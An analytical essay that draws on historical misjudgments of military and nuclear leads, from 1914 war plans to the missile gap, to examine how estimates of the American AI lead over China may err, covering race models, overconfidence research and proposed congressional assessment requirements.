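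## Conditions that made the historical assessments optimistic

The table lists ten badly wrong judgments from the historical cases, eight optimistic and two alarmed. It leaves out secrecy because secrecy kept outsiders from checking at least some of the evidence in all ten. Historians could reasonably fill in some entries differently.

| Case | Whose judgment | About what | Error | Conditions besides secrecy |
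|---|---|---|---|---|
| War plans, 1914 | German General Staff | Beating France before Russia was ready | Optimism | Army gained from the answer; no recent test; favourable assumptions |
| War plans, 1914 | French high command | Attacking in the Ardennes | Optimism | Army gained from the answer; no recent test; favourable assumptions |
| German bomb, 1939–45 | German physicists | Their lead over the Americans | Optimism | American concealment |
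| German bomb, 1939–45 | Allied scientists and officials | Germany's progress | Alarm | Inputs stood in for capability; German concealment |
| Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | CIA analysts | Date of the first test | Optimism | Inputs stood in for capability; faith in a chokepoint; uncounted leaks; Soviet concealment |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Most American agencies | Number of Soviet ICBMs | Alarm | Air Force gained from the answer; inputs stood in for capability; Soviet bluff |
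| Missile gap, 1959–61 | Khrushchev | How long his bluff would last | Optimism | Gained from the bluff; favourable assumption |
| Missile build-up, 1964–67 | American officials | Future number of Soviet ICBMs | Optimism | Favourable assumption |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | The test's planners | Where fallout would land | Optimism | No adequate test; favourable assumption |
| Bomb safety, 1958–61 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Risk of an accidental explosion | Optimism | Military wanted armed bombers on alert; no realistic test; favourable assumption |

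### Conditions that enlarge errors in either direction

Secrecy can't explain why some of these judgments were optimistic and others alarmed, since all of them were made under it. It keeps out people who might correct a mistake in either direction. Good estimates were made under secrecy too. The agencies' September 1961 forecast, which was right about the Soviet missile force of mid-1963, relied on satellites the public had never heard of.

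Self-interest can push an assessment towards optimism or alarm, depending on which answer benefits the assessor. The US Air Force wanted more missiles and gave the highest figures for the Soviet force. French officers wanted longer conscription, so they gained from believing in attacks that only long-serving soldiers could carry out. According to CIA's *Watching the Bear*, Cold War intelligence analysts leaned towards the most plausible worst case because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate seemed to cost only money. This incentive should have produced alarm, but the analysts who forecast the first Soviet bomb had leaned the same way and still predicted a date years too late, so a wrong method can outweigh an incentive.

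Counting inputs also led to both optimistic and alarmist errors. The CIA undercounted Soviet uranium and expected the Soviet bomb too late, while the missile analysts measured factory space fairly well but expected far too many missiles. Missing some of a rival's resources tends to make an assessment optimistic, but even a complete count causes alarm if the rival has other uses for those resources.

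Deception by the rival also worked in both directions. American secrecy made the Germans optimistic, while German secrecy and Soviet boasting caused alarm.

### Conditions that favour optimism

A leader who trusts a chokepoint or forgets about leaks overlooks something that helps the rival, so both mistakes make the lead look longer than it is. The reasoning is sound, but the historical evidence is thin because both mistakes appear in only one of the five cases, the Soviet bomb.

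A recent test was lacking in four of the optimistic errors and in neither of the two alarmed ones. In 1914, neither the French nor the German army had fought another great power since 1871. Designers usually fix the faults they know about, so the remaining faults are ones they have not imagined. An untested weapon can also surprise its owners by working too well, as Castle Bravo did, but that is bad for safety too.

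Favourable assumptions appear in six of the eight optimistic errors. This is partly true by definition, since historians call an assumption favourable after seeing it fail. The better question is whether the assessors could have listed it beforehand. The German staff could have, because Schlieffen's own war games had shown the French escaping by rail. Plans are especially fragile when they need several things to go right. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five hold is

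0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A planner who checks the assumptions one at a time will find each one reasonable and may never notice that the plan will probably fail.

A ninth condition is that assessors often judged the rival by their own country. Heisenberg judged American prospects by Germany's, Groves judged Soviet industry by his own difficulties, and American officials in the mid-1960s expected Soviet leaders to want no more missiles than they did themselves. All three errors were optimistic, but assessors whose own country found a task easy could overestimate a rival in the same way.

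### Choosing the option that looks best

Optimism can arise even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. Suppose a government is choosing among five weapons programmes, each of which would really take six years. Its analysts estimate each one separately. Their errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of one year, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. The government picks the programme with the shortest estimate. On average, that estimate will be

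6 − 1.16 = 4.84 years

The programme will then take six years. It will be late only because the government chose the estimate with the most optimistic error, but people will look for something that went wrong in the programme. The chosen estimate is too optimistic by an average of 0.56 years when there are two programmes to choose from, and 1.54 years when there are ten.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper in *Management Science*. Their remedy is to move every estimate towards the typical value for programmes of that kind, and to move less reliable estimates further. If the true lengths of such programmes vary about as much as the analysts' errors do, each estimate should move halfway. An estimate of 4.84 years, where six is typical, then becomes 5.42. In the example, all five programmes take six years, so the estimates should move all the way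 to six.

The economist Eric Van den Steen reached a similar result in *Rational Overoptimism* (2004), starting from disagreement rather than measurement errors. People disagree about which course of action will work, and each chooses the one they rate most highly. They therefore tend to think better of their choice than other informed people do, even though they are not optimistic in general. The effect grows with the number of options and the amount of disagreement. It also applies to appointments, since the people who volunteer to run a programme mostly believe in it.

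Selection explains states' excessive optimism about their own plans better than it explains their underestimates of rivals. A government that chooses its most promising programme will be too hopeful about it, but selection can also make a government too fearful of a rival. If five analysts estimate when the rival will have a weapon and the government prepares for the earliest date, that date will on average be too early by the same 1.16 standard errors.

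### American weapons programmes

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes a long record of optimism about new American weapons. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army told Congress that engineers had solved all the major problems of ballistic missile defence. The United States opened one operational site in 1975 and closed it within months. The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out quickly and ships lacked the power to fire it rapidly. The Army spent at least $19 billion on its Future Combat System, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before abandoning it.

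Some of this optimism was probably insincere. A manager whose programme competes for money has little reason to be frank about its problems, and Lin points out that outsiders can't tell a manager who believes the good news from one who is only repeating it. Lin also blames the military's "can-do" ethos, in which doubt looks like a lack of commitment. Programmes start because early results are encouraging, so first impressions are usually favourable, and people who stick to them stay optimistic.

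Lin's most relevant example is the American lead in missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States began deploying them in the early 1970s, and American officials expected to keep the advantage for a generation. But the Soviets soon did the same, and their larger missiles could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with only part of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis. The physicist Herbert York had called this kind of mistake the "fallacy of the last move", which means comparing a country's next weapon with its rival's present ones.

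Lin's evidence has the same weakness as the historical cases, because he picked famous disappointments. He acknowledges that people have also expected too little of some technologies. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users had not shown that they needed it. American forces now worry about depending on it too much. Lin thinks people usually expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run.

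### Mutual optimism

The best-known theory linking optimism to war comes from the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that wars usually begin when two countries have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". The political scientist James Fearon made the logic more precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), arguing that because war is destructive, there should always be a peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

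Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both think the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the attacker expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war and so does the defender. Any division that gives the attacker between 40 and 60 is better for both. Now suppose the attacker puts its own chance at 70 per cent, while the defender thinks the attacker's chance is only 40 per cent. The attacker will demand at least 60 and the defender will offer at most 50, so they cannot agree. More generally, agreement is impossible when

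attacker's estimate − defender's estimate > combined cost of war ÷ value of the prize

Here the gap between the estimates is 30 percentage points and the combined cost is 20 per cent of the prize. The two countries could in principle compare their evidence, but Fearon explained that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, so neither can believe the other's claims. He also argued that war can start without optimism, because a rising country cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong. That fits Germany's fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 rather well.

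In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism alone could not make rational leaders fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice would at first want to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob will also refuse to play with a low number, so if he agrees, he must have at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. Both should therefore play only with a 5 or 6. But then a 5 can only tie or lose, so both should play only with a 6. Two 6s tie, and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so neither should ever play. Leaders who see that an enemy is willing to fight should likewise infer that the enemy knows something they don't, and reconsider fighting.

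Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that this result depends on an unrealistic rule. In Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can always choose a settlement, even if the other would rather fight. In their own model, a satisfied country makes one offer and a dissatisfied country accepts it or goes to war. The satisfied country doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer would satisfy either kind of opponent, but a small one would save a lot if the opponent is weak. The country should risk the small offer if the probability that its opponent is strong is below

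*k* = (*p*ₕ − *p*𝓌) / (*p*ₕ − *p*𝓌 + *c*)

where *p*ₕ and *p*𝓌 are a strong and a weak opponent's chances of victory and *c* is the combined cost of war as a share of the prize. If the chances are 70 and 40 per cent and *c* is 20 per cent, *k* is 60 per cent. War follows when the satisfied country is hopeful enough to make the small offer and the opponent turns out to be strong.

Slantchev and Tarar's argument is stronger for cases like 1914, since Belgium could not have stopped the German army by proposing more talks. But in their model an "optimistic" country may have judged the odds correctly, so the outbreak of a war doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. With *k* at 60 per cent, a country that correctly saw a 50 per cent chance of facing a strong opponent would still make the small offer, and half the time it would get a war.

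The theory also has a selection problem. Pessimistic governments tend to settle their disputes, and few books are about wars that were avoided. A historian who studies only wars will find plenty of mutual optimism even if governments' estimates have no overall bias. The theory also explains little about the race for the atomic bomb, in which the two sides were not bargaining over anything.

### Experiments on overconfidence

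The psychological evidence comes mostly from tests on individuals. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had 200 volunteers play the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over newly found diamonds. Players could negotiate, do nothing or attack. Before starting, each predicted their rank among the 200. The true average rank had to be about 100, but players who avoided war had on average ranked themselves about 75th, and those who went on to make unprovoked attacks were even more overconfident, at about 60th.

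Men in the experiment were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. Higher measured testosterone was associated with higher expectations across the whole group but not among men or women separately, so the researchers could not distinguish its effect from other differences between the sexes. The experiment supports a link between confidence and aggression, though volunteers playing for small stakes may behave differently from heads of government. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, suggest why such a harmful bias might survive. In their computer simulation of competing states, overconfident states could do better than accurate ones because they seized opportunities the others missed.

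In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries who were studying at four military colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, for example that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

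Friedman scored the officials' answers by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. They knew which statements were more likely to be true, but their overconfidence outweighed the benefit of that knowledge. A randomly chosen group that spent about two minutes reading about earlier officials' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others. The reading improved their scores, but they would still have done better by answering 50 per cent every time.

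Friedman uses "overconfidence" to mean being too certain, whether or not the judgment is optimistic. An official who is too sure that the rival is ahead can be overconfident and still alarmed. In 1947, the CIA's analysts were both overconfident and optimistic when they called it "almost certain" that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1951. In Friedman's survey, 32 per cent of the statements that officials called "almost certain" were false.

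His second finding is more relevant to the direction of the errors. He gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, such as that one terrorist group had killed more civilians than another, or that it had killed fewer. The average probabilities they gave for the two versions should add up to about 100 per cent, but they came to 110, and they exceeded 100 for 244 of the 280 pairs. People apparently find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false, so the wording of a question can bias the answer. Officials will tend to be too hopeful if they ask whether a plan will succeed, and too fearful if they ask whether the enemy is building hundreds of missiles. Asking half the analysts the opposite question would be an easy precaution.

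These were quick answers to a survey, whereas many people work on official estimates. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. He suggests that organisations can restrain overconfidence and even overcorrect it. However, other research has found that groups of like-minded people make overconfidence worse.

### Whether the cases are typical

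The cases here were chosen to explain optimism, so the ratio of eight optimistic errors to two alarmed ones is very weak evidence that governments usually overestimate their position. US estimates of foreign nuclear programmes are a fairer check, because they cover many programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's study cataloguing these estimates, reports that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'. An archival researcher who compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes also reported both exaggerated panics and unwelcome surprises, in Good Authority.

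The political scientist Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgments in American National Intelligence Estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Friedman's summary, the early judgments were quite overconfident and later ones improved. None of this supports a general rule that governments underestimate their rivals. The Soviet bomb is a good example of how an underestimate happens, but an analyst who moved every forecast several years earlier because of it would have exaggerated other countries' programmes.

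### What the accurate judges had in common

Several of the people who judged correctly asked what other evidence they would see if the common view were true. Rudolf Peierls did this when he read the German physics journals, and the US Army did it in 1960 when it argued from the absence of expected traces of Soviet missiles. This method works only when the rival can be observed well, so it would have failed with Soviet physics, where censorship hid nearly everything.

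Better organisation may also have helped. Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, describes the historian Vince Houghton's argument that American intelligence succeeded against the German bomb programme because General Groves controlled the whole intelligence effort, and failed against the Soviet one because that effort was less centralised. Groves's control probably helped his teams move fast, but they could also follow an army into German laboratories, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Groves's own forecasts of the Soviet bomb were among the worst.

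Accurate judges are also easy to pick out afterwards. The Army and the Navy were right about Soviet missiles in 1961, but an agency that always guessed low would also have seemed right that year, and its estimates would have been clearly wrong by 1970.

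## Whether estimates of the American AI lead share these conditions

Eight conditions recurred in the historical errors. The table gives a judgment on whether each applies to current estimates of the American lead in AI, and to Chinese estimates where there is enough evidence.

| Condition | American estimates | Chinese estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partly present | Partly present |
| An interest in the answer | Present | Present |
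| Inputs standing in for capability | Partly present, mainly in forecasts | Unclear |
| Concealment or bluff by the rival | Partly present | Partly present |
| Faith in a chokepoint | Present | Absent |
| Uncounted leaks | Mostly absent | Unclear |
| No realistic test | Absent for released models, present for military use and control | The same |
| Favourable assumptions | Present | Unclear |

### What outsiders can test

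In 1948 the CIA's analysts could not examine any Soviet reactors. American evaluators can now download DeepSeek's models, run any test on them and study their parameters. Chinese evaluators can prompt released American models but usually can't inspect their parameters, so the Americans should be better able to assess their rival.

Errors are also discovered sooner. American agencies took nearly four years to correct their inflated forecasts of the Soviet missile force, whereas it was clear within about two weeks that DeepSeek's R1 had not caught up. But the lead is also much shorter now, so a four-month error about an eight-month lead is proportionally as large as a two-year error about the American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years.

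Tests of released models cannot show how good either side's unreleased models are. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest. American companies hold models back too. A company usually has commercial reasons to release a good model fairly soon, but a military laboratory has none. There is very little public evidence of how well either country's armed forces use AI.

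Total computing power is also hard to see, and it matters more now that developers run AI agents in large numbers. Benchmarks measure how good a model is, so they will show two countries with equally good models as level even if one has the chips to run ten times as many copies.

Khrushchev could boast about his missiles because foreigners could not count them. If a Chinese company exaggerates what a released model can do, outside testers can expose it within days. The company can still train the model to do well on public tests, which would alarm Americans, or hide a stronger model, which would make them too optimistic.

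### Conditions that still favour optimism

Estimates of the present lead measure what models can do, which is much better than counting factory floors. Forecasts still depend heavily on inputs, because predicting how good Chinese AI will be in 2028 requires assumptions about China's supply of chips.

American policy also treats those chips as a chokepoint. They are a better one than uranium was, because a rival can't get advanced chip-making machines by prospecting for them. But a chokepoint works only if the rival needs what the owner controls. The Cipher Brief reports that the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but that none had received any because Beijing was steering them towards Chinese suppliers. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, or China's chip shortage may be milder than Americans suppose.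 An American forecaster who assumes a severe shortage could be making the same mistake as the CIA's uranium analysts.

Of these conditions, attention to leaks has changed most. The forecasters of the 1940s barely considered espionage, but Congress now often discusses distillation. Officials may even overestimate the effect of leaks. An official who attributes most Chinese progress to copying will expect the American lead to grow quickly once the copying stops, which may be too optimistic.

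The most important favourable assumptions concern what a lead in models is worth. It will bring a lasting national advantage only if American companies keep their models under control, chip restrictions keep working, the armed forces and the economy put the models to use, and AI speeds up American research at least as much as Chinese research. Each condition may be likely on its own, but all four together are much less likely. Few public estimates of the lead mention any of them.

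Estimates of how far ahead released American models are today therefore share few of the old conditions. Forecasts share more of them, and so do claims about what the lead will achieve.

Assessors may still be judging the rival by their own country, which was a ninth condition in the historical cases. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American policymakers and technology leaders have projected their own hopes and fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI) onto China. This habit made Americans too optimistic about Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but with China it would cause alarm by making the country seem more intent on AGI than it is.

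### Whether there is a race

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield fears that experts will imagine an "AGI gap" as they once imagined a missile gap. He pictures well-meaning people deciding that a rival, most likely China, has more than a 10 per cent chance of building AGI first, and then pushing for an American sprint costing about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, the sprint would mainly make a dangerous technology arrive sooner.

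The best evidence for this view concerns China's aims. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would require. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

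The US Army argued from missing evidence in much the same way in 1960. This test would have missed the American race, because Washington has not pooled its computing power either. Yet American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, far more than the sprint Belfield imagined. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have also said they want to build AGI, though their companies have much less money than the American ones. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the Chinese state is not racing to AGI.

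Belfield's two historical cases also differ from the present one because the rival in each had little or no capability. China has models that anyone can test, and they are only months behind American ones. Americans are therefore not imagining China's ability, though they may be wrong about its purpose.

Even if China stated its purpose honestly, others might not believe it. Belfield recalls that President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and had the weapons destroyed. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, which is partly why it built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

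### Who gains from the race story

Transformer's article, which draws on a paper its author wrote with the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes how companies have used the race to win contracts and resist regulation. It cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

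This critique's strongest point is that the same story is used to support opposite policies. Anthropic invokes competition with China to argue for withholding chips, and Nvidia invokes it to argue for selling them. Since both draw the conclusion that suits them, the story is probably not the reason for their positions. But this is little evidence about whether the story is true, because companies with something to sell can still be right about a rival.

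### A small lead, or the wrong lead

Other people worry that Americans are complacent. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) published a coalition letter warning congressional leaders that the American lead was real but fragile. There is some precedent for this worry, since American officials in the mid-1960s knew they were ahead in missiles and wrongly expected to stay ahead. An AI lead of a few months is easier to lose than the missile lead was, because one good Chinese model or a change in the chip rules could remove much of it.

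Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different reason to value the lead when he announced that the United States and China would draw up a protocol on AI. He said the two countries could have useful talks "because we are in the lead". Groves and others expected the atomic monopoly to provide similar leverage, but it brought no agreement on controlling the bomb.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of RAND describe five races and argue that concentrating on a lead in models is a mistake. The United States may be narrowly ahead in building the most capable models, but they consider its position more precarious in using AI for national security, adopting it across the economy, and supplying the world's AI infrastructure. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid.

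There is some evidence that good models do not lead to wide use. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's finding that the United States ranked 24th in AI adoption, at 28 per cent, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore. The military part of the argument is harder to check. Kahl and Mitre contrast slow American procurement with China's policy of civil-military fusion, which is supposed to get private technology to the army quickly. Americans know that policy largely from official plans, which do not show its delays, so the comparison may be too alarming.

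In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race, because a race has a finish line and countries will go on developing AI indefinitely. They add that the leader helps its followers by showing what works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, but the release proved that reasoning models were worth pursuing, and DeepSeek produced R1 four months later. If Arbel and Tokson are right, an American breakthrough would add less to the lead than a forecast based on past trends suggests.

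Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, which depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. The main threat to their argument is AI that improves itself, since a country that built it a few months early might pull further ahead every month. They expect hardware and electricity to limit this, but they cannot rule out a growing lead.

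The following evidence would help to separate these views.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is imagined | Beijing keeps directing money towards applications in industry | Beijing pools computing power, and leading scientists stop publishing |
| The race story serves those who tell it | Estimates change when a speaker's interests change | Interested and disinterested forecasters prove equally accurate |
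| The danger is complacency | The lag shrinks on one fixed set of private tests | The lag holds steady or grows on those tests |
| Models are the wrong measure | Countries with similar models differ greatly in military and economic results | Results follow closely from who has the best models |

Researchers could collect most of this evidence. Scoring forecasters only requires waiting for the outcomes, and evaluators could run the same private tests on every major release. Military results are the exception, since neither side will publish them.

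### The objection to nuclear comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons say that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, while AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to electricity and the steam engine. Asking which country had electricity first would make little sense, because what mattered was how widely each country used it.

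Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself informative. Nuclear history also provides concepts for describing how rivals behave.

The objection is strong against expecting an AI lead to work like an atomic monopoly, because the Soviet bomb had a first test on a known date, whereas a country can lead in hacking and trail in robotics. The objection is much weaker against using nuclear history to study how assessors go wrong. The CIA's analysts trusted a chokepoint too much in 1947, and their successors could make the same mistake about a general-purpose technology. Some AI abilities also resemble weapons more than electricity does. A model either can or can't break into a well-defended network by itself, and a government would want to know when a rival's model first could.

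### What each mistake costs

An optimistic government may neglect its defences and lose its lead without noticing, while an alarmed one may cut corners on safety and provoke its rival into doing the same. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models part of this trade-off as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams hate losing to each other.

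Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the follower might then take fewer and overtake it. If the leader wins with precaution *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must cut its own precautions to just under *s* − Δ, which is also the payoff it could then expect. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the most precaution the leader can safely take is

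*s* = Δ / *e*

up to the maximum of 1. A bigger lead allows more caution, and more enmity allows less.

The paper does not consider mistaken beliefs about the lead, but this rule shows how they could affect the race. Let *e* be 1 and the true lead 0.5. A leader who knows this takes a precaution of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. An alarmed leader who thinks the lead is only 0.2 takes a precaution of 0.2 and still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. An optimistic leader who thinks the lead is 0.8 takes a precaution of 0.8. A follower who sees this can overtake with a precaution just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is then slightly over 70 per cent. These numbers do not describe any real programme, but both mistakes make a disaster more likely, and only optimism also lets the follower win.

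The paper's best-known finding is that more information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both take full precautions and the risk is zero, because taking fewer precautions would improve their chances of winning too little to be worthwhile. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is 42 per cent.

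Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the same question in a model where the better team does not always win. They found that teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners to win when they learn they are close. The Armstrong model can illustrate both effects. In this example, the leader has a capability of 1.6 and enmity is again 1.

| Follower's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
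|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0% |
| 1.4 | 20% | 80% |

Emery-Xu and his colleagues also found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small advantage makes victory much more likely. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz summarises, races between closely matched rivals are also especially dangerous, and spending on safety can backfire if it encourages a country to deploy an immature system sooner.

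Published tests of American and Chinese AI models mostly show that the two countries are close, and in these models of races, knowing this increases the danger. Evidence that the Chinese state is not trying to build AGI would be reassuring, since a rival that isn't trying is in effect far behind. American officials would therefore gain more from learning about China's aims than from a more exact figure for its lag. But they can't choose to learn only reassuring facts, and the models of races leave out one benefit of information, which is that two governments need some way of checking each other before they can agree to slow down.

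They also leave out war. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments could each believe it would win a conflict. Better information would reduce that danger even where it intensified the race.

### Proposed official assessments

The American government already has one regular source of estimates. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities*, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $10 million for 2026 and instructed it to evaluate Chinese models and estimate the gap. CAISI, which tested DeepSeek V4, is part of that institute.

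In November 2025, James Moylan of Guam and two colleagues in Congress introduced a broader measure, the *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would require the Secretary of Commerce to report on Chinese AI within 180 days and then every year for three years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 47 to 0 to advance it in January 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). In June, Moylan offered the same text as an amendment to what appears to be the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

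Jon Husted and Mark Warner's Senate bill, the *China AI Power Report Act*, would make the Secretaries of Commerce and State jointly responsible for the report. It is probably one of the four bills on Chinese technology that IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reported in August. If the House adopted Moylan's amendment, the Senate would still have to agree to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a defence bill that had passed the full House with one that had passed only the Senate's Armed Services Committee. If Congress does not enact the report requirement before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

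Other proposals overlap with this one. The Star reports that a House spending bill drafted in June would require the State Department to report on China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) lists a proposal to add progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China. That report can be out of date when it is published. DefenseScoop describes an edition released just before Christmas that discussed Chinese developers' progress in 2024, so its information was about a year old, and most estimates of the American lead are shorter than that.

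Congress also gave the Pentagon a body with a wider remit, the AI Futures Steering Committee, in the defence law of December 2025 (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The committee must forecast the development of advanced AI, assess where adversaries are heading and plan how the Pentagon will govern its own systems. This is closer to net assessment than the other proposals, because it covers both sides and includes control of the systems. But Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. At the end of June they could find no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up.

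Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that a future government programme to build AGI include a body to track rivals. The body's analysts would have good technical knowledge but would work for a programme whose budget might depend on how threatening the rival looked.

The China AI Power Report Act would help most with chokepoints and leaks. The Secretaries would have to estimate how many restricted chips had reached China, what share of China's computing power they supplied, how much computing power Chinese companies rented abroad, and how well export controls were working. The Act would also reduce secrecy, because the main report would be unclassified and would have to give priority to important undisclosed systems. The report would also have to compare Chinese figures with American ones where possible.

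It would do less about the other conditions. The first five of the report's sixteen subjects concern chips, chip factories and the tools for designing and making them, so readers could easily mistake China's inputs for its capability, although the report would also cover how Chinese models perform. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so it would be judging its own work. The Senate version reduces this problem slightly by involving the State Department. The report would describe how the Chinese army uses AI and how China tries to prevent loss of control, but it would not have to examine American control. It also would not have to list assumptions, record dissents or attach probabilities to its forecasts.

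This could be partly offset if each report had to state publicly how many AI chips China had made in the past year and how many it was likely to make in the next. From the second report onwards, anyone could compare the government's forecast with its own later count.
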